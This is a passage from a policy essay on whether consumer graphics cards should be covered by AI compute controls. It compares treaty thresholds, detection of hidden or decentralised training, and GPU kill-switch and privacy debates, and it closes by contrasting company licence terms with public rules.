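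The exemption applies only if somebody makes reasonable efforts to keep gaming cards from being useful in large clusters and to stop anyone from stockpiling them. Nvidia already limits links between cards, which helps with the first part. Aarne and Petrie also suggest a small tax on general-purpose chips or fast networking, which would encourage makers to sell hardware more like a games console, on which owners can't easily run whatever they like. Most gamers might not mind, but the many who learn programming on their own graphics cards would.

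The claim about protected weights is the weakest step in the argument. Developers have published the weights of many capable models, so criminals can download one instead of stealing it, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can now prevent people from using these models. The claim that large companies don't use gaming cards at scale is also out of date if the reports of bulk buying in China are right. But the point about recalling old cards doesn't depend on either claim, and it seems to be the strongest part of the argument.

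### The case for strict limits

Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Under their draft treaty, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100 accelerators, or more than 1,280GB of memory, would have to be in a monitored facility. The definition of an AI chip may include hardware designed for other purposes, so a large enough group of gaming cards could count.

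Under the treaty, which measures computing power by total processing performance (TPP), 38 RTX 5090s in one building would exceed the limit. Five servers with eight cards each would be over it, while the seven-card machine from Vietnam would be far below. Governments would also make reasonable efforts to track chip sales larger than the equivalent of one H100, or about two and a half RTX 5090s. These rules would not affect a gamer who bought one card.

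These limits wouldn't stay adequate. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds every year. To keep the same protection, the limit would have to shrink just as fast. A limit of 38 cards would become four after two years, one after three, and less than half a card after four. At that point, they write, "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous".

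Scher and colleagues oppose government monitoring of gaming computers, which they doubt is possible and call "certainly not morally desirable". They would instead ban research that makes AI training more efficient. They say such a ban would normally be a bad idea, but it would affect perhaps tens of thousands of specialists, whereas monitoring home computers would affect hundreds of millions of people.

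So the two camps barely disagree about single gaming cards. Their dispute is about what happens as small models improve. Aarne and Petrie argue that better methods also help whoever has the most computing power, who can use stronger AI to defend against weaker AI, so governments need to control only the most advanced models, even as the frontier moves. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including biological weapons, may be cheap to carry out and nearly impossible to defend against. If they are right, exempting gaming cards is safe only as long as efficiency research is controlled, which it currently isn't.

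### Training spread over many small sites

Controls on large data centres also depend on training needing a large data centre. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) concluded that if dangerous training needed less and less computing, the search for hidden sites would be the first part of an AI treaty to fail. Satellites can reliably find a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s), but may miss smaller ones.

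They left consumer GPUs for later research, but their figure of ten megawatts gives an idea of the risk. That would power about 17,000 RTX 5090s, not counting cooling. In 100 days, at 35% of peak speed, these cards could perform $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations, 11 times the amount at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. The same power would run enough H100s to perform nearly three times as many operations. Koopmanschap and Barten also note that hundreds of thousands of AI accelerators, and perhaps millions, have no publicly known owner. Efforts to find secret sites should start with those accelerators.

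Networks of home computers would be even harder to find, because they have no single site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes a company that links its own data centres from a community that pools its members' computers with nobody in charge. A community network could include gaming cards, and it might be impossible to shut down, since the remaining computers would carry on if a government seized some of them. These networks are particularly well suited to adapting a finished model, because much of that work is generating practice answers, which each computer can do without waiting for the others.

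Some people see this as a reason to protect gaming cards from restrictions. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents training on consumer hardware as a way for networks of small actors to build capable models without the big companies' data centres. Kryś and colleagues don't take a side on whether that would be good overall, but the benefits they list include less concentrated power and the chance to learn from private data that never leaves its owner's computer.

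It is uncertain how soon training on home computers might matter. Aarne and Petrie think that training very powerful models this way will probably never be feasible. Epoch AI thinks it is technically feasible, and that the obstacle is finding enough computers. The largest such projects used about a thousandth of the computing that went into the biggest models of 2025. Their computing had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading companies, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued.

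Epoch AI thinks decentralised training will stay behind the frontier this decade, but will still limit how small a model governments can regulate through data centres. The largest volunteer project so far, Folding@home, which simulates proteins for medical research, would have performed about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations in 100 days at its peak, roughly as many as it took to train GPT-4. Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulations and AI training are very different work, so the figure shows only the rough scale of computing power volunteers could assemble. A network that paid its members as well as Bitcoin does could grow much larger.

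To lower that limit, a government would have to control what people do with computers at home. The evidence doesn't come close to justifying this, but it does support keeping count of very large purchases, which would bother almost no gamers.

### Kill switches and privacy

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a statement against building remote controls into GPUs. It followed a Chinese regulator's summons over alleged security risks in the company's AI chips (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025). Nvidia therefore had customers to reassure, though that doesn't make its arguments wrong.

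NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* points out that GPUs are used in MRI scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. It argues that if a manufacturer or government could switch them off remotely, so could anyone who stole the key or found a flaw. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a way to read them. Researchers soon found flaws in the chip, and people didn't trust a device with a built-in backdoor. The statement compares a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the buyer's parking brake. It accepts software such as "find my phone" as different because the owner chooses to use it.

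Aarne and Petrie had addressed much of this four months earlier. They share the fear of hidden weaknesses, and mention suspicions that America's National Security Agency planted some in two encryption standards. They propose publishing the design with a reason for every choice, and having rival countries review it together. If the countries still didn't trust each other, each could supply its own security processor, and the chip would lock unless both processors' outputs matched.

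They also separate three functions that Nvidia's statement conflates. Nobody can switch off a chip that only proves what it has done. A chip that enforces a fixed set of rules applies them equally to every owner. Only the third type, the one that resembles the dealer's parking brake, lets somebody choose a particular owner and disable their chips.

These answers are fairly good for data centres, but not for gaming cards. Ansari notes that a single sealed security processor is easier to protect than thousands of small ones but becomes a single point of failure, which is Nvidia's objection. Ansari also argues that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible, because the inspector always has to learn something. A cloud company can accept that as part of doing business. In a home, the same readings could reveal when somebody is awake, how long they play and perhaps what they are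 working on.

Nvidia's conduct hasn't always matched its own principles. The 2021 limiter wasn't a kill switch, since nobody could trigger it from outside, but it was still a restriction that Nvidia built into the cards and owners couldn't turn off. Nvidia also praised software that customers choose to use, but has since made its location-checking software compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States.

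### A company's rule or a public one

Nvidia sets the rules for using GeForce cards and profits from those rules. It was able to add the data-centre clause, and later drop the exception for miners, without consulting anyone.

Defenders of this arrangement can say that a company has much less power than a state, since Nvidia can't imprison anyone and customers who dislike its terms can buy from AMD. Competition would be a good safeguard if the market had several strong makers, but Nvidia sells more than nine cards in ten and most AI software depends on its platform.

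A legislature has to publish its rules, and it doesn't earn more when it makes them stricter. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare public control of computing power to a tax system, in which the law defines what people owe, officials collect it, and auditors check the result. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows how public control could also be fast. Its director could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the member governments on its council agreed to keep it, whereas Nvidia faces no comparable check when it edits a licence.

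But rules made by governments can be unaccountable too. Congress exempted American export controls from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review. A gamer in Shanghai who can't buy an RTX 5090 has no vote in the country that made the rule, which has already changed direction several times. Ansari warns that leading AI companies could capture a licensing system and use it to hold back academics and open-source developers, and that an authoritarian government could abuse one. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would threaten freedom more than their treaty would. That may be true, but it is a reason to control large data centres, and extending the controls to gaming cards would add little.

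The most troubling rules are those that companies make to satisfy a government. Micro Center's form was stricter than the law, but customers couldn't challenge it as they might a regulation, because officially it was only a shop's policy. The shop couldn't easily relax it either, for fear of what the government might think.

Lawmakers could regulate the limits that makers place on cards rather than the cards themselves. They could require makers to list on the box every use that a card blocks or slows, and forbid them to add such limits after the sale without offering a refund. They could also require any licence that bans use in data centres to define "data centre". Nvidia could still sell gamers a cheaper card under these rules, and a university would know before ordering cards whether it was allowed to use them as planned.
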